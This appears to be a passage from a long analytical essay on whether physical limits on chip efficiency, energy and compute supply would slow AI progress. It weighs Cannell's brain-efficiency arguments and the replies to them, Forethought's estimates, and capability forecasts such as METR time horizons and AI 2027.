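Cannell was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who had written that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell answered that a million-fold improvement would leave less than 1 eV for each synaptic operation, too little for an ordinary device to flip even one switch reliably. He doesn't expect large gains from software either, because evolution searched for good neural circuits for half a billion years and kept finding similar solutions, and AI researchers have since arrived at neural networks too.

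### Objections to the numbers

The forum user DaemonicSigil replied to Cannell in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has to erase at most 16 bits, which takes about 0.32 eV at the Landauer limit. Reliable bits need higher energy barriers, but a computer could in principle recover the extra energy. Cannell responded that he meant conventional computers, which don't recover it, and agreed that he should have said so every time.

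| Operation | Energy (eV) |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 0.018 |
| Multiplying two 8-bit numbers, DaemonicSigil's minimum | 0.32 |
| 8-bit operation at the estimated CMOS ceiling | 5,200 |
| 8-bit analog multiplication, Cannell's minimum | about 10,000 |
| Synaptic operation, with the brain at 10 watts | 620,000 |
| 8-bit operation on NVIDIA's Rubin | 640,000 |

Cannell's minimum is close to the CMOS ceiling that Ho and colleagues reached by a different method, so he is probably about right for conventional chips. Rubin already uses about as much energy per operation as the brain, but the two kinds of operation aren't equivalent. Cannell thinks the brain's 10¹⁴ operations may be equivalent to 10¹⁶ on a graphics processor, because most of a processor's arithmetic is spent on connections that would be inactive in the brain. On that basis, the brain is about 100 times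 as efficient as Rubin and roughly as efficient as the CMOS ceiling allows.

Cannell's model of wiring held up worst under criticism. DaemonicSigil pointed out that moving a bit has no thermodynamic minimum energy. Another user, spxtr, gave the counterexample of a 100-meter coaxial cable, which loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, 200 times less than the model's lower bound of 10. Such a cable is far too thick for a chip, and Cannell had mentioned that wires trade off energy against width and speed.

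Physicist Steven Byrnes explained why chips waste so much more energy than the cable in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a bit that can be distinguished from noise. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so wires running at the transistors' voltage use about (500 ÷ 0.7)² ≈ 510,000 times as much energy as they need. Tiny voltage converters beside each transistor, or switches that respond to lower voltages, could remove most of this loss. Researchers have built some of these devices in laboratories, but Byrnes doesn't expect manufacturers to adopt them soon.

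Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, offered a prize for checking them. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), he split the prize among four participants, including Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and spxtr, and wrote that the debate had made him much more skeptical of Cannell's ideas. He thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he judged the contest as a layman.

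The count of operations is also uncertain. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* objected that nobody knows how much of the brain's activity thinking requires. Comparing the brain with a computer that imitates its circuits can show how efficiently the brain runs those circuits, but a different algorithm might need far fewer operations.

### A brain the size of a factory

Energy efficiency matters much more to an animal that has to find its own food than to a company that can buy more power. The top reply to Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) was that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Byrnes noted that the electricity for an AI using 1,000 times the brain's power would still cost less than a minimum-wage worker. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the 20 kilowatts such an AI would use cost $1.20 an hour.

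Cannell's own figures support this objection. He estimated that 1,000 graphics processors could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network at human speed, using about 1 kilowatt per copy. A one-gigawatt site, with 410 megawatts reaching its chips, could run 410,000 copies. If manufacturers could build hardware as efficient as the brain, running one copy at 1,000 times human speed would take about 10 kilowatts, and the same site could run 41,000 of these faster copies.

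He doesn't deny that AI could far surpass people, but he rejects a jump of many orders of magnitude within hours or days. His better argument against such a jump is the limited supply of chips. In 2023 he counted fewer than a million high-end processors in the world, which together could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. He guessed that training human-level AI would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and each further level ten times as much as the last. At the upper figure, the next level would take 10²⁷ FLOP, more than all those processors could perform in a week.

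But the number of chips keeps growing. Manufacturers will have sold about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. By the same arithmetic, these could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP a day, enough to train that next level in six hours. No lab controls all of them or could run them at their peak. A lab with 1 million H100-equivalents at 25 percent utilization would need about 46 days. Under Cannell's bound, a takeoff within hours therefore still looks implausible, but a takeoff within months does not.

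### How much room Forethought finds

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how far effective compute could rise before software, chip technology and chip production reach their limits. They call the paper a rough research note and leave out regulation and other human constraints.

For chip technology, they take about two orders of magnitude from the estimated CMOS ceiling. To go further, they start from the Landauer limit, which allows 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and returns one, so it loses 8 bits, and they round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps:

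3 × 10²⁰ ÷ 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule

Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, or about 6 in the paper's totals. Physics sets the maximum number of erasures per joule, but the figure of ten erasures per operation is an assumption about circuits that nobody has built.

To estimate the ceiling on chip production, Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and assumed that this share could grow 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy that the economy captures now. Together, these would allow 300,000-fold growth, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing the Sun's entire output would add another nine. The amount of sunlight is well known, but capturing 3,000 times today's energy on Earth would take roughly half of the sunlight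 that the planet absorbs.

The software estimate comes from an analogy with human learning. A person uses about 10²⁴ FLOP to learn over a lifetime. The estimate puts the training of a future model, GPT-6, at 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming that training compute would grow by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. (This projection predates the models OpenAI has since released under that name.) If each of the model's operations were as useful as one in the brain, matching the efficiency of human learning would reduce training compute by five orders of magnitude.

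They then add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improving on the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, their learning material could be much better, and biology limited what evolution could produce. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of about 13.

Cannell puts the training compute equivalent to a human lifetime at 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, almost the same starting point as Davidson and colleagues. They disagree about whether the brain's way of learning is close to the best possible, and the dispute about wires and electronvolts can't settle that question. Cannell takes evolution's long search as evidence that the brain's method is close to the best, while Davidson and colleagues take the constraints on that search as evidence that it isn't.

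### The total under cautious assumptions

More than half of Forethought's total for Earth comes from software. The software estimate is already out of date, because no publicly known training run has come near 10²⁹ FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶. If these models are roughly comparable to a person, the gap to human learning is about two orders of magnitude rather than five.

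The cautious column below adds only the lowest figure for improving on the brain, 4, and uses the low end of the CMOS ceiling, 24 times Rubin's efficiency. For production, it assumes AI will never use more electricity than the whole world does today, about 3.5 terawatts, or 120 times what all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need. The last column also assumes software can never learn more efficiently than people do.

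| Orders of magnitude left | Forethought | Cautious | Human learning as the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | about 9 | about 5 |

The total falls from 24 to about 5, which is still more than Davidson's best guess of 4 for the transition to AI that could automate all cognitive tasks. However, most of the room for growth in the last column comes from hardware, which takes years to build. Software alone could raise effective compute only a hundredfold, and a software intelligence explosion would stop there.

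A hundredfold gain could still matter a lot. One reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* expected software to improve by one to three orders of magnitude before it needed new hardware, perhaps by two within 6 to 12 months. The reader found that alarming enough. Cannell says humans acquired language after their training compute grew to ten times that of other primates, through a brain three times as large and a childhood about three times as long. He considers the acquisition of language a one-time change, so another tenfold increase need not bring anything comparable.

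### Distance and speed

The amount of improvement a physical ceiling allows has little to do with how fast that improvement can happen. Suppose software can improve by another 13 orders of magnitude, or about 43 doublings, and the first doubling takes 30 days. All 43 doublings would take 81 days if the returns to research, r, are 3, but more than 80,000 years if r is 0.7.

A nearby ceiling on one factor does not stop progress in the others. A 2020 forum post, *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, observed that transistors were within about three orders of magnitude of the Landauer limit and predicted that progress would slow in 10 to 20 years unless researchers found better algorithms. A reader replied that researchers were already finding them. OpenAI had measured a 44-fold drop over seven years in the compute needed to train an image-recognition model, or about 1.7-fold a year.

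Suppose the efficiency of AI chips stopped improving today. Sales of AI computing power would then grow only as fast as the chips' power use, about 1.84-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. If algorithms keep cutting the compute needed sixfold a year, effective compute grows as follows:

with efficiency gains: 2.5 × 6 = 15-fold a year

without them: 1.84 × 6 ≈ 11-fold a year

A gain of four orders of magnitude would take 3.8 years instead of 3.4, a delay of about five months. The true delay would be longer because labs would also have less compute for experiments than on the old trend. If software progress varies with research compute to the power 0.45, as in Greenblatt's formula, it slows a little more each year, and the same gain takes about 4.8 years.

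### Which ceiling comes first

Dividing the room left for improvement by recent rates of progress gives a rough order in which the limits would be reached. Software has recently improved sixfold a year and chip efficiency 1.36-fold, while the power AI uses has grown 1.8-fold a year.

| Ceiling | Factor left | Years at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software matches human learning | 100 | 2.6 |
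| Software, cautious estimate | 10⁶ | 8 |
| CMOS efficiency, central estimate | 120 | 16 |
| Software, Forethought's midpoint | 10¹³ | 17 |
| Solar power on Earth | 300,000 | 21 |
| Landauer limit for 8-bit arithmetic | 3 million | 49 |

Software could therefore reach its ceiling before any of the hardware does, or after conventional chips have stopped improving at the CMOS ceiling. AI research would probably push software toward its ceilings first, since better algorithms need no new factories. If algorithms improved three times as fast as they do now, a hundredfold gain would take about ten months. In that time, chip efficiency would rise by about 30 percent at its usual pace, and the CMOS ceiling would still be about 90 times higher than the efficiency chips had reached.

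## What happens to capability forecasts if compute growth slows?

Some models predict that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of AI capabilities. In others, AI that does research makes up for much of the lost compute, so the delay may be only a few months. We can't yet tell from past data which models are right, because compute has kept growing. So far, forecasters have predicted hardware much more accurately than the AI capabilities it would make possible.

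### A model in which compute drives everything

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, derives how that trend depends on compute.

The horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute C times algorithmic efficiency A. Its growth rate is therefore

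growth of horizon = e × (growth of C + growth of A)

where e is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 percent.

Algorithmic progress comes from experiments and gets harder as A rises. If E is experiment compute, then

growth of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

A can grow at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast. That requires

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

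The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If labs keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E grow at the same rate, and the first equation becomes

growth of horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Both the horizon and compute grew steadily through 2025, which implies that e stayed constant. If e remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

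Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate e at 0.454. With r at about 0.95, from an earlier estimate for OpenAI, the horizon should grow 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.89 times as fast as compute. This fits OpenAI's actual record fairly well, since the two grew at nearly the same rate.

To test whether e is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family uses the same algorithms throughout, so only compute varies. A single value of e fit both families well across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, although the horizon leveled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't consider this evidence decisive, since it covers only two families.

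The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030. In these projections, spending stays close to the past trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. The forecast also assumes that compute per dollar will keep improving at its past rate.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
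| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. The delays are longer if the leveling-off in the largest models is real. The one-week milestone, for example, is then delayed by seven years instead of two. Including human researchers changes little. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

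None of these versions includes AI researchers, and the main one assumes there is no software intelligence explosion. The delays are therefore those a slowdown would cause if extra research labor couldn't replace compute.

The assumption of steady growth has also weakened. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. On three of the measures, including METR's horizon, the best fit gave reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, a separate trend line two to three times as steep as the line for other models. The largest training runs did not start growing faster at the same time. But reasoning models use more compute for reinforcement learning and for answering, and the slowdown model doesn't count the compute used for answering. The steeper trend is therefore evidence that e can jump when methods change,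 but only weak evidence that progress doesn't depend on compute.

### Forecasts that let software run ahead

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described how AI might automate its own research and reach superintelligence within about a year, during 2027. That was their single most likely year, and their median dates were somewhat later. The explosion in the scenario comes from software, while hardware grows at an unremarkable pace. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, published alongside the scenario, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's latest estimate of actual growth is higher, at 2.6-fold a year.

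In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replaced its forecasting models with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had, largely because its forecast had AI speeding up research less before that point. In the new model, effective compute growth depends on trends in compute, human labor and AI automation. In August 2026, the group added a simulation of the leading lab's training runs and found that this made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower.

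Slower compute growth delays takeoff only modestly in one forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that if progress continued at 65 percent of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Adding the slowdowns they expected in training compute and hiring moved it six months to a year later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

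The December version's forecast depends far more on another assumption, that each doubling of the time horizon can take less effective compute than the one before. A commenter replying to the blogger titotal removed this assumption, so that the horizon grew exponentially with effective compute, as it arguably had until then. This moved the model's date for automated coding to 2042.

Partly because of this sensitivity, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, turned to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo put it at 2 in August 2026. He estimated that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that coding would be fully automated at an uplift of about 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so full automation would arrive in about May 2028. Unlike the full model,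 this simple version doesn't include compute, so slower compute growth would change the date only by lengthening the five-month doubling time.

The forecast dates moved again in November, after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given that less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a lab would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

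In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's finding concerns only AI research. Moving from superhuman AI research to superhuman work of every kind may depend on collecting data in other fields, which METR didn't study. He also doubts the size of the gain in labor. OpenAI's researchers estimated that the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's compute or 40 percent of its staff to keep using frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. From this, he calculates that AI makes each researcher only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10 to 12 percent.

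Compute could explain part of the rest. In the formula Tadepalli uses, doubling a lab's experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. By the same formula, halving it would slow progress by about 18 percent, not counting the effect of any lost training compute.

The table compares how the forecasts treat hardware.

| Forecast | Is compute an input? | Does algorithmic progress depend on it? | Can software progress feed itself? | Main prediction |
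|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the horizon trend | Only implicitly | Not modeled | Not modeled | One-month tasks at 50% in 2029 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Yes | Entirely | No | One-month tasks at 50% in 2033 |
| *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model | Yes | Partly | Yes | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

### Dettmers and Fu on the end of hardware gains

Some researchers expect hardware improvements to stop altogether. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the institute Ai2 known for methods that let models run on less hardware, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that physical limits on computation leave few gains to be made. He repeated the case in *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a January 2026 podcast debate. Moving data to and from memory limits what a faster processor can achieve, and each further gain in AI capability takes a larger increase in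 compute than the last. Dettmers concludes that progress has to flatten if graphics processors no longer improve meaningfully.

Dan Fu, who leads the low-level chip software team at the cloud company Together AI, replied that developers waste most of the hardware they already have. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), training uses about 20 percent of the chips' capacity, and inference often uses less than 10 percent. Fu thinks that designing software and hardware together could improve performance by another order of magnitude. He also calls models a lagging indicator, because today's models were trained on older, smaller clusters.

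Fu's figure for training matches the measured 21 percent on NVIDIA's B300. However, the gain from better utilization is available only once. Even perfect utilization would raise training compute only fivefold, and the supply of AI computing power now grows that much in less than two years. Fu's full tenfold gain would equal about two and a half years of growth. That could help a lab through a temporary shortage but could not replace a decade of steady hardware growth.

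Dettmers's premise doesn't fit the newest chips well. Energy efficiency at constant precision rose about 3.4-fold in the four years from the H100 to Rubin, though he is right that memory is a serious constraint. Even if chips stopped improving, progress would flatten only if neither building more chips nor improving algorithms could make up for it, and the physics of chips doesn't establish that.

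### If compute growth halves in 2028

If a lab's compute grows fourfold a year until the end of 2027 and twofold a year afterward, its growth on a logarithmic scale halves. In the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double every 14. A milestone that was one year away at the start of 2028 on the earlier trend would instead take two years, and one five years away would take ten.

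A small extension of their model can include AI researchers, so that research input grows with software as well as with compute. Let f be the percentage by which research input rises when software efficiency rises by 1 percent. If the returns to research are 1 and researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the growth rate of software itself changes each year by

growth of compute + f × growth of software − growth of software

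in proportional terms. The subtracted term reflects ideas getting harder to find.

If f is 0, software eventually grows only as fast as compute, as in the original model. If f is between 0 and 1, software's growth rate settles at 1/(1 − f) times that of compute. AI researchers then speed up progress, but permanently halving compute growth still eventually halves software growth. If f is above 1, software growth keeps accelerating even if compute stops growing.

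The table shows how long effective compute would take to rise by four orders of magnitude from the start of 2028. Davidson's best guess is that the transition to AI that could automate all cognitive tasks requires an increase of this size. In every row, software efficiency initially grows fourfold a year.

| Feedback f | Compute stays on trend | Compute growth halves | Delay | Software gain in 2028 if compute growth halves |
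|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 years | 6.1 years | 2.8 years | 3-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.5 years | 4.4 years | 1.9 years | 4-fold |
| 1.25 | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 5 months | 16-fold |

In the first two rows, later milestones would slip even more. In the last row, the delay never grows much beyond five months, because gains from software soon exceed any gains from compute. That row omits the time needed to train each new model, which would increase both of its figures.

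Published estimates of f fall on both sides of 1. Ho and Whitfill's figures imply between about 0.3 and 0.7, while Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is 1.2. A year of slower compute growth might not show whether f is above or below 1. A threefold gain in software is hard to distinguish from a fourfold one because estimates of algorithmic progress differ by much more than that, though a 16-fold gain would probably be noticeable.

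### How the forecasts have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The table combines some of Todd's results with predictions from *AI 2027* and its supplement.

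| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI compute, end of 2026 (*Compute Forecast*) | 44 million H100-equivalents | about 50 million |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
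| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | reached in April |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (median of over 1,000 researchers, 2024) | about 2054 | September 2026 |

The first row is the only one about hardware. The 44 million is the forecast of 100 million for the end of 2027 divided by 2.25, the growth factor for one year. At that rate, the gap between 44 million and 50 million is about two months of growth. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was off by more than three years, since he had not expected a score of 97 percent until 2030.

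Misjudged hardware therefore explains very little of the error. Todd says he made his own mistakes partly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores, where a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20.

Forecasters overestimated the size of the largest training run. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that compute was mostly on pace with *AI 2027*, but that probably no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. The underestimates of capability are more striking because labs reached scores above the forecasts with smaller runs than many forecasters had assumed.

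The largest swings have come from estimates of how much AI speeds up research. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* accepted an estimate that AI had made researchers 1.6 times as productive. Todd calculated that this would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs compute. Half a year later, the AI Futures Project estimated a 1.7-fold speedup at Anthropic.

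Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google at an 80 percent success rate. Time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measures in its own research, and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* are over 110 times as long as either company's. By this measure, the *AI 2027* scenario was far too optimistic, even though its hardware forecast was nearly right.
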